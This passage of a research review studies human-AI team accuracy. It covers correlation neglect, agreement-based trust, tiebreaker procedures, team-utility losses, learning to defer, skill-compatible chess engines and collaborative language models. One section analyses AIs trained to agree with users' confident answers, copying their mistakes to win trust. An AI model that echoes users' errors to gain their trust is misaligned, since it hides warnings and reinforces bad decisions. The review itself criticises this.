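Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but many participants chose to solve an image themselves and then copied the answer the AI had already given them. The rate of copying was 45% with the bonus on every image, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with no bonus.

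The gains in accuracy could easily be due to chance, because they were small and each group had 60 people. The overall gain from the targeted bonus was 0.09 standard deviations, and the gain on images where people usually beat the AI was 0.25. Holstein and colleagues report the gains as statistically significant after giving some participants more weight than others.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 15 right answers in five minutes with the targeted bonus, 16 with no bonus and 17 with the bonus on every image. An employer who needs the most right answers in a fixed time would therefore have no reason to pay the targeted bonus, though it might make sense for one who needs each answer to be right.

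## Users who give the AI's advice the wrong weight

Many people blend an AI's answer with their own opinion instead of accepting it outright or checking it, so the result depends on how much weight they give it. An ideal user would set that weight correctly, and better information could only help her. But a more accurate AI can leave a real user worse off, because she may count the same evidence twice or trust the AI for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

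### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a doctor suspects a tumor because of a shadow on an X-ray. If the doctor treats an AI's reading of the same X-ray as independent confirmation, the doctor counts the shadow twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* models it for yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally likely. The evidence consists of many small pieces, each of which tends to favor the right answer but can mislead. The person and the AI each add up the pieces they have, and the capability of each is proportional to the number of pieces. Someone with capability u who decides alone is right with probability Φ(√(u/2)), where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in Li and Steyvers's formula. A capability of 1 gives an accuracy of 76.0%.

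Let the AI's capability be m times the person's. The overlap o is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Her trust t is the weight she gives the AI's total, where 1 means taking it at face value and 0 means ignoring it. If she neglects the overlap completely, she adds t times the AI's total to her own and chooses the answer that the sum favors.

The sum favors the right answer by u(1 + tm) on average, with a variance of 2u(1 + t²m + 2tom). The term 2tom comes from the shared evidence, whose random errors she counts twice. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives

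team accuracy = Φ[√(u/2) · (1 + tm)/√(1 + t²m + 2tom)].

The AI makes her less accurate when the fraction is below 1. Squaring it, cancelling and dividing by tm turns this condition into

m < 1 − 2(1 − o)/t.

The right side is positive only if o exceeds 1 − t/2, so below that overlap even the weakest AI does no harm. Above it, a stronger AI can do more harm than a weaker one. The fraction falls as m rises when

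m < (t + 2o − 2)/[t(t + 2o)],

which again requires o to exceed 1 − t/2.

Suppose a person has a capability of 1 and trusts the AI fully (t = 1), and the overlap is 0.9. Under the formula, her accuracy falls until m reaches about 0.29 and stays below her unaided accuracy until m reaches 0.8.

| AI's capability | AI alone | Person who double-counts | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| no AI | – | 76.0% | 76.0% |
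| 0.1 | 58.8% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| 0.3 | 65.1% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| 0.8 | 73.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| 1.0 | 76.0% | 76.6% | 76.6% |

To see why a weak AI hurts, suppose this person has 100 pieces of evidence. The AI with a capability of 0.3 has 30, and she already has 27 of them. When she adds its total to her own, those 27 count double and her other 73 count once. This distorts her judgment, and the 3 new pieces are too few to make up for it. If the AI had the same 100 pieces, every piece would count double and her answer would stay the same.

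This is an inversion, because the 59% accurate AI gives a better team than the 65% accurate one, but only by 0.3 percentage points. The person would do better without either AI. In this model, a person whose trust is 1 or less can lose at most about 1.4 points, whatever her own accuracy, even if the overlap is complete.

Differences in how much two AIs overlap with the person matter far more. An AI with a capability of 0.6 and no overlap is 71% accurate alone and raises the same person to 81.4%, while the 76% accurate AI in the table raises her only to 76.6%. An ideal user would also prefer the first AI, because it gives her more information she lacks. Making an AI larger leaves the expected overlap unchanged if it only adds pieces drawn at random from the same pool. The researchers suggest training the AI on what people miss.

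Double counting can do more damage when people estimate a number instead of choosing an answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calculates the AI's effect on such estimates as the value of its new information to an ideal user, minus a penalty for misusing it. Suppose a person's own evidence is as informative as what everyone knew beforehand, which gives her an average squared error of 0.500. An AI has half as much evidence as she does, and she already has 85% of the AI's evidence. The new information would lower an ideal user's error by 0.004, but the penalty for double counting is 0.040, so her error rises to 0.536. As in the yes-or-no model with full trust, a weak AI does harm whenever the overlap exceeds one half.

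### How people weighed advice on ChatBench

The yes-or-no model has been applied to ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered test questions with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis used 2,199 cases in which a worker answered alone, saw the AI recommend a definite answer, and then answered again. The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% after they saw the recommendation.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
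|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Team | 85.1% | 79.5% |

GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank from 9.7 points to 5.6 when users worked with the AIs, but it did not reverse. The original analysis of ChatBench found the same pattern. The team with GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. The difference between the team with Llama and Llama alone could be due to chance.

Workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved (t = 0.285). At that weight, double counting could hurt them only if the overlap exceeded 0.86. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and practically zero in moral reasoning. A second method gave much higher estimates, 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, but both are also well below 0.86. The data rule out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely,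 but they can't show how much people double-count, because one method implies that people noticed about a third of the overlap and the other implies that they noticed all of it.

Users who give the AI's advice only a quarter of the proper weight would still change many of their answers. The researchers calculated that on questions GPT-4o always gets right, its evidence amounts to odds of about 200 to 1. A quarter of that weight leaves odds of about 4.5 to 1, slightly more than the 3.7 to 1 odds that a very confident worker was right. In practice, when workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it about 70% of the time.

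A simulated rule that chose the answer more likely to be right followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The rule used only the worker's confidence and the AI's record on each question, but the workers could also read the AI's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

Giving an AI too little weight hurts the team more when the AI is better, which narrows the better AI's lead. But if people give two AIs the same low weight, and the AIs overlap equally with what people know, the better one still makes the better team unless the overlap is very high. On ChatBench, workers responded almost identically to the two models in an analysis that accounted for whether the worker and the model were each right. Each worker used only one model, so this comparison is between different workers.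 For the order to reverse, people would have to trust the more accurate model less.

### Trust that depends on agreement

People may trust a more accurate model less if it contradicts them more often. Under the rule in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, how often the AI agrees with a person when she feels sure determines how often she takes its advice when she doesn't.

Suppose the questions have two possible answers, the person is right on a share a of the cases where she feels sure, and the AI is right on a share s of them. If their errors are independent given the true answer, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

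agreement = as + (1 − a)(1 − s) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)s.

If the person is always right when she feels sure, her trust in the AI rises by one point for each point of accuracy. If she is right 80% of the time when she feels sure, it rises by 0.6 points, and if she is right half the time, it doesn't rise at all. On trick questions, she may be wrong more often than right, in which case she trusts a more accurate AI less.

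Suppose a user feels sure about half of the cases. She is right on 80% of those and 50% of the rest. One AI is right on 95% of the cases in each half. A second AI copies her answers where she feels sure and is right on 95% of the rest. A third AI is always right.

| | 95% accurate everywhere | Copies her where she feels sure | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone accuracy | 95% | 87.5% | 100% |
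| Agreement where she feels sure | 77% | 100% | 80% |
| Team, where she feels sure | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Team, where she doesn't | 84.7% | 95% | 90% |
| Team, all cases | 82.3% | 87.5% | 85.0% |

This inversion is much larger than any that double counting produces. The team does better with the copying AI than even with the perfect one, which contradicts the person in a fifth of the cases where she feels sure and is right whenever it does so. The assumption of independent errors matters little here. The team's accuracy would be 84.1% if the 95% accurate AI made all its errors where she is also wrong, and 81.9% if it made them all where she is right.

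The researchers tested AIs on the images of objects and dog breeds that Mahmood and colleagues had used. They trained one AI for accuracy, a second to agree with people on images they were confident about, a third for images people were unsure about, and a fourth for the team's result. A fifth system showed the answer of the second or third AI, whichever was more confident.

| | AI alone | Team |
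|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained for unsure cases | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Combined system | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The AI trained for the team's result was 4.9 points less accurate than the standard AI, but its team was 1.8 points more accurate, which is an inversion. The combined system's team performed best, but the system was also the most accurate on its own, so its advantage over the standard AI is not an inversion.

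The users in this test were simulated. Their mistakes and confidence came from 4,644 labels that people had given to 500 images, and the assumed rule determined when they took advice. The test therefore shows what would happen if people followed the rule, not whether they do. The live experiment with these images gives some reason to doubt that they do, because people still benefited from an AI that was often wrong where they felt sure.

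A second simulation involved college applicants from two groups. Test scores predicted success better in one group, and grades did in the other. A system that switched between two specialized models did better than a single model, and its advantage was largest when the groups were equally common and needed very different models. Some of this advantage may have come from extra information, because the switching system had each applicant's group and the single model had only grades and test scores.

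### The case against copying people's mistakes

An AI that copies people's errors gains their trust by not disagreeing with them. In the worked example, the 95% accurate AI would contradict the person in 23 of every 100 cases where she feels sure. She would be wrong in 19 of those cases and right in 4. The copying AI would give none of these 23 warnings, so she would lose the second opinion that could have caught those 19 mistakes.

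In the model, the lost warnings make no difference because the person would have ignored them anyway. If she acted on some of them, the accurate AI would help her more. It would become the better teammate if she accepted its answer more than 69% of the time when it contradicted her and she felt sure, assuming her trust elsewhere stayed the same. The ChatBench workers followed GPT-4o in about 70% of disagreements, but in many of those they had little confidence in their own answer.

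An AI can also gain a person's trust by copying her even if its advice is bad in other cases. If the copying AI were right on only 30% of the cases where the person is unsure, she would still accept all its advice there. The team would be right 55% of the time, compared with 65% for the person alone. In the image simulation, the AI trained to agree similarly lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 60.7%. The researchers warn that an AI designed to agree can reinforce people's poor decisions.

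Having the AI copy people's answers when they feel sure is easier to defend if those answers are nearly always right, because the AI then copies few errors. But an accurate AI would earn almost as much trust in that case, so copying gains little. If people are often wrong when they feel sure, copying earns far more trust than accuracy does but hides many more mistakes, and in medicine the patient would bear the consequences. A doctor who later learned the right diagnoses might also notice that the AI had shared her mistakes and stop valuing its agreement.

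### Combining separate judgments

Double counting and trust based on agreement are problems only because the person has to decide how much weight to give the AI. An organization can remove that decision by changing the procedure. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges without advice, breaks the tie.

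On a yes-or-no question, this is a majority vote among two people and an AI. When the two people agree, their answer wins whatever the AI's answer is. The AI affects the result only when they disagree, so

team accuracy = (share of cases both people get right) + (share on which they disagree) × (AI's accuracy on those cases).

A less accurate AI can still be the better teammate, but only if it is more accurate on the cases where people disagree. If each person is right with probability a, the AI is right with probability s, and all errors are independent, team accuracy is a² + 2a(1 − a)s. This rises with s, so the more accurate AI is always the better teammate in that case. If a is above 50%, the more accurate AI also reduces the number of ties. An AI gains no advantage by making the same mistakes as one of the people, because nobody's trust depends on whether it does.

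Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with ordinary AI advice in 10 datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments in total on skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines and other subjects. Separate judgments were more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. In four of the datasets, other participants also saw explanations of the AI's answers. Separate judgments did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in 2, and worse in 3.

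The gain came from disagreements in which the AI was right. People who received its advice changed their answer only 34% of the time in these cases, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. Tiebreakers did worse when the AI was wrong. They rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who received its advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in most disagreements, so the gain was larger than the loss.

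The low figure of 47% suggests that the same cases tend to be hard for people and AIs. Separate judgments prevent a person from counting shared evidence twice, but a misleading X-ray can still lead all three to the wrong answer.

These results come from recombining answers people had already given, and nobody used the procedure itself. A tiebreaker who knew a case was in dispute might judge it differently. The procedure also needs people who are good at the task. All three comparisons in which it did worse involved fake hotel reviews, which people detected only 51% of the time without help, while the AI was right 87% of the time.

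The worked example has the same weakness. With the 95% accurate AI and two people like the one described, separate judgments would be right 83.5% of the time if all errors were independent. That is better than the 82.3% with advice from the same AI, but worse than the 87.5% with the copying AI, because the tiebreaker is guessing in half the cases. A tiebreaker who was right 80% of the time on both halves would raise the result to about 91%, without hiding any disagreement.

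Berger and colleagues likewise suggest using experts as tiebreakers. In their data, the least accurate third of people did 17 points better with a tiebreaker from the top third than with AI advice, but about 1 point worse with a tiebreaker from the bottom third.

The procedure also takes more work, because a second person had to judge about a third of the cases on average. If people would judge every case themselves even without the procedure, the extra 4.45 points of accuracy are worth the added effort only when the solving cost λ is below about 0.13 × (1+β), which is 0.27 for an error penalty β of 1 and about 1.3 for a β of 9. The procedure is harder to justify if people would otherwise accept many of the AI's answers without working on the cases, because it requires the first person to solve every case.

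## Training a model for team utility instead of accuracy

A developer can change what a model learns, while a buyer can only choose among finished models. The answers a person discards add nothing to team utility, so a developer might train a model to do well on the answers the person will accept, even if it does worse on the rest.

### A loss function with a flat part

Training adjusts a model in small steps to lower its average loss, where the loss measures how bad the model's output is on each training case. Most classifiers use log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability z that the model assigns to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues replaced it with the negative of the team's expected utility. In the accept-or-solve model, this utility is (1+β)z − β if the person accepts the answer, and does not depend on z if she solves the case herself.

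In their main experiments, a and β were 1 and λ was 0.5, so the threshold was 0.75. These are the values for a yes-or-no question:

| Probability given to the right answer (z) | What the person does | Expected utility | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | accepts a right answer | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.80 | accepts a right answer | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 0.74 | solves the case | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | solves the case | 0.50 | 1.20 |
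| 0.20 | accepts a wrong answer | −0.60 | 1.61 |

Log-loss improves whenever z rises, but expected utility stays at 0.50 while z is between 0.25 and 0.75, so its gradient there is zero. When Bansal and colleagues started training from random parameters, the models were unsure about most cases and the loss never changed. They therefore trained each model with log-loss until its accuracy stopped improving, then switched to the new loss.

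This gave training a direction, but cases can still get stuck in the flat part. If the model is confidently wrong, the new loss pushes z upward only until the person stops accepting the answer, and then nothing pushes the model to get the case right.

### Results on six datasets

Bansal and colleagues used two synthetic datasets and four real ones. Scenario1 imitates their figure with groups A and B, and Moons is a standard test dataset whose classes no straight boundary can separate. The real data covered German loans, credit risk (Fico), reoffending, and deaths in hospital (MIMIC). On each dataset they trained a linear model and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 50 splits of the data. They simulated a person who followed the threshold exactly.

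They measured utility in two ways. Expected utility is calculated from the model's predicted probabilities, as in the table above. Realized utility, which they call empirical, is the average payoff the decisions earned. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for the model trained with log-loss and the second is for the model retrained for the team.

| | Accuracy | Expected utility | Realized utility |
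|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear model** | | | |
| Scenario1 | 0.858 → 0.693 | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Moons | 0.885 → 0.865 | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| German loans | 0.754 → 0.739 | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Credit risk | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Hospital deaths | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
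| **Neural network** | | | |
| Scenario1 | 1.000 → 0.900 | 0.826 → 0.906 | 0.854 → 0.911 |
| Moons | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.944 → 0.993 | 0.989 → 0.995 |
| German loans | 0.752 → 0.716 | 0.530 → 0.503 | 0.618 → 0.562 |
| Credit risk | 0.725 → 0.481 | 0.472 → 0.500 | 0.574 → 0.500 |
| Reoffending | 0.674 → 0.506 | 0.467 → 0.500 | 0.521 → 0.500 |
| Hospital deaths | 0.881 → 0.880 | 0.719 → 0.768 | 0.799 → 0.770 |

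Expected utility rose in 10 of the 12 rows, usually with some loss of accuracy. The linear model on Scenario1 gained the most, 0.102, while losing 16.5 points of accuracy. (The text of the paper puts its new expected utility at 0.606, but the published table implies 0.626.)

Realized utility fell in 9 of the 12 rows, including all 8 with real data. Only the two Scenario1 rows are inversions in realized utility, and one of them has a baseline that is easy to beat. That baseline, a neural network trained with log-loss, was right on practically every Scenario1 case, so a person who accepted all its answers would earn about 1.00. Its realized utility was 0.854 because its confidence was too low on some right answers. Raising its stated confidence would have increased utility more than the retraining did, without reducing accuracy.

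On the credit risk data, the retrained linear model learned to be uncertain about every case. The person then solves every case herself and earns 0.50, the same as she would without an AI. The figures for reoffending imply the same outcome. The accurate credit model had a realized utility of 0.575, so the simulated person was better off with it than alone, and retraining removed that benefit. Bansal and colleagues instead cite that model's expected utility, which was only 0.487, as a warning that an AI can leave a team worse off than a person working alone.

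### Why expected utility rose while realized utility fell

Suppose a person accepts a group of yes-or-no answers that all have a stated confidence of x, and a share p of them are right. With β = 1, the right answers have an expected utility of 2x − 1 each and the wrong ones 1 − 2x, so

expected utility = (2p − 1)(2x − 1), and realized utility = 2p − 1.

If 90% of a model's answers are right and its confidence is 90%, expected utility is 0.64 and realized utility is 0.80. Raising its confidence to 100% raises expected utility to 0.80 without changing any decision. Bansal and colleagues argue that expected utility encourages calibrated confidence, but in the accept region their loss is lowest when confidence is as high as possible for any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

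The results fit this explanation. For the linear model on hospital deaths, expected utility rose and realized utility fell, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.106 to 0.005, with expected utility still the lower of the two. Much of the gain in expected utility probably came from the model's higher confidence, and the loss in realized utility from answers that crossed the threshold without being reliable enough.

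Bansal and colleagues considered whether training had instead stopped at a poor solution. To check, they cut each dataset to two features and searched all linear models exhaustively. The model with the best expected utility still had lower realized utility than the log-loss model on five of the six datasets. When they searched directly for the best realized utility, they gained 0.068 on Scenario1 and 0.034 on Moons. On the real datasets, they gained only 0.007 for reoffending and 0.005 for hospital deaths, and on the two credit datasets the chosen model did slightly worse on new cases because it had fitted the training data too closely.

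The gains also depended on the person's accuracy, a, and the error penalty, β. When a fell from 1 to 0.8, the person accepted more answers, and the linear model's gain in expected utility rose from 0.102 to 0.324 on Scenario1 and from 0.013 to 0.133 on credit risk. Raising β from 1 to 5 raised the threshold for accepting an answer to about 0.92, and the gains on Scenario1 and hospital deaths fell to zero.

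On the German loans, by contrast, the gain grew from zero to 0.118 at the higher penalty. The accurate model's expected utility there was 0.367, below the 0.50 of a person working alone, so retraining mostly undid the harm of using that model. All these gains are in expected utility, and part of each may again reflect higher stated confidence.

### Letting the system decide when to ask

In a different approach, called learning to defer, the system rather than the person chooses whether to decide a case itself or pass it to the person. The person doesn't have to learn where the AI fails, but the developer needs examples of people's answers to learn where people fail. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained systems to defer, aiming to improve both accuracy and fairness.

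The true objective is again hard to train on, because the number of wrong final decisions jumps when the system switches from deciding to deferring. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives a smooth substitute that extends log-loss to a classifier paired with a "rejector", which decides when to defer. The paper proves that the substitute is consistent, meaning roughly that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing it also gives the best system by the true objective. The loss of Bansal and colleagues has no such guarantee. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later extensions of learning to defer that handle several experts, limits on each expert's workload, and question answering with language models.

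In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) studied when it helps to train a classifier together with the rule for when to consult a person. The usual method trains the most accurate classifier first and then adds the rule, with a fixed penalty for each question. Their joint method blends the two answers for each training case, giving weight q to the person's answer and 1 − q to the classifier's, and computes the loss on the blend. If q is 0.9, the classifier's prediction makes up only a tenth of the blend, so a mistake on that case has little effect on the loss, and the classifier learns more from the cases it will handle itself. They also built a version that estimates how much the person's answer would improve the decision and asks only if the improvement exceeds the penalty.

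They tested both versions on galaxy images that volunteers had sorted into five classes, and on 127 lymph node slides that pathologists had checked for cancer under time pressure. The total loss was the error rate plus the cost of consulting people. Joint training generally matched or beat the usual method, and two conditions increased its advantage.

Joint training helped smaller networks more. A small network can't learn everything, so it matters which cases it learns. The version of joint training that estimates the value of asking reduced the loss on galaxies by an average of 39% for a one-layer network and 9% for a two-layer one. On the slides, the simpler joint method cut the loss by up to 15% with 20 hidden units but made no difference with 50.

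When a missed cancer counted the same as a false alarm, the two-layer networks did about equally well with or without joint training. When a missed cancer counted twice as much, joint training reduced the loss by up to 10%. With so few slides, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Joint training also changed where the classifier made its mistakes. On the slides, 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the cases. The usual classifier misclassified 29% of that group. The jointly trained one misclassified none of it, but it made more mistakes in a group where the pathologists were almost perfect. The total loss fell by only 2%, since the pathologists could already handle most cases.

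In one class of galaxies, the jointly trained system had a higher error rate than the usual one when it worked alone, but a lower one when it could consult people. It consulted them slightly more often, but Wilder and colleagues found that this did not fully explain the improvement. They did not report the same reversal for the whole dataset. The people's answers also came from existing records, so the study did not test how people respond to a system that sends them only the cases that are hard for it.

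Learning to defer can't replace advice where the law or a hospital's rules require a person to make every decision. It also doesn't stop people from forming their own views about when to trust the system's decisions, as Bansal and colleagues note.

### Giving more weight to cases where people are unsure

The second AI in the dog-breed experiment learned from ordinary log-loss, but with different weights on the training images. Mahmood and colleagues assumed that a person takes the AI's advice only when her confidence in her own answer is at or below some cut-off, which may vary from person to person. If F(C) is the chance that the cut-off lies below her confidence C, then

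expected loss on a case = F(C) × (her loss) + [1 − F(C)] × (the AI's loss).

Training can change only the second part, so the best weight for each case is 1 − F(C). If every cut-off between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the weight is 1 − C, so an image on which people are 90% confident counts a seventh as much as one on which they are 30% confident.

These weights avoid the flat part of Bansal and colleagues' loss. They depend on the person's confidence instead of the model's, so the developer can fix them before training starts, and every case with a weight above zero still guides training. Bansal and colleagues also considered weights, but theirs would have changed with the model's output, and early attempts tended to oscillate.

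The method needs an estimate of people's confidence. As a stand-in, Mahmood and colleagues used the share of people in their pilot study who gave the most popular answer for each image. They then trained a separate model to predict this share for the other images.

The inversion in the live experiment is better evidence for team training than the results of Bansal and colleagues, because it comes from decisions that people made. The paper on the live experiment lists the gain from 82% to 86% on easily recognized objects as statistically significant in its table but insignificant in its text. The overall gain of 7 points doesn't depend on this detail.

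In simulated college admissions, the method helped the team most when the standard AI was good at the same cases as people, since an AI with different strengths already complements them. When people misjudged their own ability, weighting by their confidence worked better than weighting by their actual accuracy, because their confidence determines whether they listen to the AI. The method usually helped even when the researchers assumed the wrong distribution of cut-offs. In further simulations, it helped AIs trained for more or less time than those in the live experiment, although the size of the gain varied.

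These weights hold the person's willingness to listen fixed. Under the agreement rule in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, training also has to balance giving good advice where the person is unsure against agreeing with her where she is confident.

### Chess engines that suit a weaker partner

In a task with many steps, a teammate can make an excellent move that leaves its partner in a position the partner can't handle. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues studied this with chess engines in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). The strong engine was Leela, which plays far above human level. The weak partner was Maia, which imitates human players and in most tests played at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

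The experiments used two team versions of chess. In the tag-team game, a coin toss before each move decides which partner plays it, and the partners can't consult. In "hand and brain", the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece, and the weak partner (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type. People play this version too, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the brain he often picks moves that are not the best but suit his partner.

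Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of engine for the strong role. The first searches ahead using only Maia's evaluations of moves and positions. The second looks a move or two ahead, accounting for the moves Maia might play, and picks the option with the best average outcome. The third is Leela, trained further on games that Leela and Maia played as a team. Each engine teamed up with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. A win share of 50%, counting each draw as half a win, means the two teams are equally good.

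| Strong partner | Alone against Leela | Tag team | Hand and brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with Maia's judgment | 0.5% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Short look-ahead | 14.0% | 66.5% | about 56% |
| Leela retrained on team games | 12.5% or less | 55.0% | about 56% |
| Maia itself | 0% | 7.5% | 27.5% |

Playing alone, all three engines lost badly to Leela, but their teams beat Leela's in both games. A weaker engine isn't necessarily a better teammate, since a second Maia in the strong role did far worse than Leela (last row).

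Hamade and colleagues measured each move by how much it lowered the team's chance of winning. In the tag-team game, the look-ahead engine lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. But its weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, 0.84 less than the 4.21 lost by Leela's weak partner.

Part of that difference came from hurting the other team. A version of the engine that only set traps for the opposing Maia won 62.5% of the points, and one that only tried to help its own partner won 57.0%. A doctor's AI has no opponent to trap, so the 57.0% is a better guide to what this kind of training could do for advice.

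The advantage also depended on knowing the partner. The first engine's share in the tag-team game fell to 41.5% when its partner was a stronger Maia that it had not been designed for. The look-ahead engine's share fell to 44.0% with a version of the engine Stockfish that played about as well as the weak Maia but in a very different style. With models of 23 individual players, for whom it used the nearest general version of Maia, its median share was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead with 18 of them. No people played in these experiments, and a real partner might learn to follow up Leela's moves, which Maia could not do.

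### Language models trained to work with people

Some newer studies apply the idea to language models and test the result on live users. Developers usually train a chatbot on ratings of single replies, which rewards it for answering at once even if the request is unclear. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead scored each reply by how the rest of the conversation was likely to go, with a second language model simulating the user. The score combined success at the task, a deduction for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The first two parts closely resemble team utility, with the deduction representing human effort.

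They trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B this way and had 201 people write documents with the help of the trained model, the original, or the original with an instruction to ask questions. People using the trained model finished 10.4% faster than with the original and 15.6% faster than with the instructed version, which often asked unnecessary questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher. The writers rated the quality of their own documents, so the study doesn't show whether other readers would have preferred the documents.

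The trained model also answered fewer clear questions directly. On a reading test, it did so for 72% of them, compared with 90% for the original model, but it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16%. A benchmark made up only of clear questions would therefore favor the original. This is the closest the study comes to showing that a less accurate model can be a better teammate, since it didn't compare how often the models were right without a user. In simulated conversations about hard mathematics problems, the trained model reached the right answer more often (16.5% against 11.0%), so there is no sign that it gave up accuracy there.

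In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to limit the length of its suggestions. Long suggestions often start well but then include a wrong assumption that the programmer has to find and fix. For each point in a set of existing programs, the researchers took the longest continuation that was still predictable to a language model and trained the assistant to write only that much. The assistant completes routine code and leaves the real decisions to the programmer, so the point where each suggestion ends partly determines the accept and solve regions.

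Eighteen programmers used two assistants for 15 minutes each: this one and an untrained version that could suggest up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time.

| | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per programmer | 333 | 208 |
| Average length, in characters | 82 | 44 |
| Share accepted | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 12.9 | 9.6 |

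Programmers accepted slightly fewer suggestions from the trained assistant, about 17 instead of 21, but had some 120 fewer to reject. Of the 18 programmers, 78% said they would prefer to use it. Ellis and colleagues did not compare how well the two assistants program on their own, and the live results don't show whether people solved more problems. In simulations with a language model as the programmer, the trained assistants led to more correct programs. Those simulations also used a score that falls with every token the programmer reads and five times as fast with every token it writes, which is one way to put the effort of checking and solving on the same scale as success.

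Live tests of agents that act alongside a person are also small. In *NestRL* (2026), 25 people played a cooking game with an agent trained to adapt to a partner who is adapting to it. They completed 79.6% of deliveries, more than with a rival agent called PACE. Their results also improved over the rounds, while results with PACE stayed about the same. The comparison doesn't show a more accurate agent making a worse partner.

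More capable models may divide work sensibly without training for teamwork. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four language models share a small maze with a person. Each side controlled one figure, and either figure could reach the target. On every turn, the model chose whether to move its own figure or let the person move theirs. The models could see the whole maze but were not told which figure was closer to the target.

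GPT 5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B solved nearly every maze alone. They gave the person the first move in 78% to 83% of games when her route was shorter and almost never otherwise. Command R, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, often involved the person, but not according to whose route was shorter. In this task the more capable models were also better at handing over at the right time, which makes it less likely that a less accurate model will be the better teammate. The human players were four of the paper's authors and the mazes were five-by-five grids, so the result may not carry over to work in which the person's advantage is harder to see than a shorter path.
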